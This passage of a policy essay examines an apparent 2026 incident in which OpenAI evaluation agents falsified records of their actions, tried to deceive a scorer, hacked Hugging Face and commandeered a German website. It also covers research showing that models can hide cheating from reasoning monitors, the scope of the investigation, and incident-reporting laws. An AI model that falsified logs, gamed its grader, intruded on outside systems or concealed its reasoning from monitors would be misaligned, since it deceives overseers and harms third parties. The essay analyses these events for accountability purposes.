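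The two sides disagree most about whether people will still be able to see what more capable agents are doing. Agents had falsified parts of the record of their actions in about 7 per cent of the transcripts that Wijk and colleagues examined, although the observed changes were small tests. The agents did not seem inclined to alter their written reasoning, which is why investigators could follow the attack closely. That may not last. OpenAI's researchers reported in 2025 that a model penalized for reasoning about cheating could learn to cheat without mentioning it. A company can use older safety methods to work out what it needs to monitor, but these methods offer little help if the agent's reasoning becomes misleading.

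### The word "rogue"

Several writers object to calling the agents "rogue". Cybernetic Forests' *Models Don't Go Rogue* rejects the word. The day after OpenAI's disclosure, Komaitis (2026) warned in *The Real Lesson of OpenAI's 'Rogue' Agent Isn't Alignment* that the debate over alignment and containment could miss the main lesson. According to VUB, the mathematician Ann Dooms argues that treating software like a person protects serious technical blunders from scrutiny.

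Calling an agent "rogue" can draw attention away from a company that set impossible tasks, left the reasoning monitor off and let the evaluation continue after an alert, much as factory owners once drew attention away from the machine by blaming injuries on the worker's character. But the agents did not simply do as they were told. In Scientific American, Marius Hobbhahn says hacking another company was definitely not an acceptable way to complete the task. In the same article, Stephen Casper of Harvard criticizes OpenAI for not already monitoring agents' whole sequences of actions. An investigator can describe what the agents were trying to do and still hold the company responsible.

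### An investigation on the company's terms

OpenAI chose the outside investigators, which an airline cannot do after a crash.

| | NTSB | METR and Redwood |
|---|---|---|
| Authority to investigate | Law | Invitation from OpenAI |
| Scope | The Board decides | OpenAI set the dates and agreed seven questions with the investigators |
| Evidence | The Board can demand it | OpenAI supplied about 1,300 transcripts and the message board, but not the main model |
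| Publication | The Board decides | OpenAI could remove non-public information |

OpenAI limited the investigation to events between 26 June and 13 July, and nearly all the transcripts came from 7 July or later. The investigation did not cover the effectiveness of the safeguards, the origins of the behaviour in training or OpenAI's response. The outside researchers therefore did not examine why the observation of late May led to no action, or why the evaluation continued after 27 June. The public knows about these failures mainly because OpenAI described them, and OpenAI has an obvious interest in how they look.

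The investigation was still worth having. OpenAI's technical report says that the agents were trying to find solutions online, but the outside researchers showed that most of the agents already had a way to produce the answers and wanted to deceive the scorer. A company that believed the first explanation might concentrate on hiding the answers better. OpenAI also invited the researchers back twice and gave them more data when they pointed out gaps. They spent six days on site in total and took no payment, but used about $400,000 of free computing credit. They acknowledged worrying that their report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future, and say this affected some drafting and redaction decisions but not their main conclusions.

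A commenter on the forum version of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning* wanted companies to give investigators the same level of access the NTSB has, by law if necessary. The NTSB depends on companies too, since manufacturers' engineers help it establish the facts, but the manufacturers do not write its conclusions or choose which weeks it may examine.

To explain an agent's behaviour, investigators need to know which tools it had, what it wrote as it reasoned, and how the company trained it. Tools alone can cause trouble. In 2024 an agent with access to a researcher's computer made changes that left the machine unusable, although nobody had rewarded it for breaking anything. METR wants outside experts to be able to run the models involved and analyse the training data. Outside experts could do neither in the Hugging Face case, so they could describe the agents'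 behaviour much better than they could explain its origins.

Prosecutors have more power to demand documents, but people who fear a lawsuit tend to say less. CyberScoop's *OpenAI* reports that 15 state attorneys general wrote to OpenAI asking for more information, and that Alabama's attorney general issued a subpoena. Congress has also taken up the question, with a bill from Senator Ed Markey in September 2026 and a bipartisan bill in November.

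### Duties to report

Since January 2026, California has required developers of the most advanced models to report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. The law defines these incidents mostly by death, injury or catastrophe, none of which the attack on Hugging Face caused. One clause covers a model that deceives its developer to get round controls, but it excludes tests designed to provoke that behaviour and applies only if the behaviour shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Whether the attack qualified under this clause is debatable. The European Union also requires makers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents, and it too defines these largely by the resulting harm.

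Near misses can therefore escape both laws, although they are the least harmful source of warnings. OpenAI's agents had also taken over a German website in the spring and used it as a message board. ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Rogue AI Agents wreak havoc as concern grows at OpenAI* (2026) quotes a CNBC report that company officials knew for weeks before the public did. Barkett and colleagues recommend a confidential reporting system like the one NASA runs for pilots, which could collect such cases before anyone is hurt.

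In *AI giants are one big mistake away from catastrophe*, Bhardwaj argues that companies should act before governments make them. He calls the largest AI companies hostages of one another, because one company's recklessness can push the others to follow. He cites the nuclear industry as proof that self-regulation can work. After Three Mile Island, American utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects and rates their plants. The comparison is useful, but the utilities had two advantages. Most of them sold electricity in separate regions, so a cautious utility did not lose customers to a bolder one. They also knew that if the institute failed, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission could shut down their reactors.
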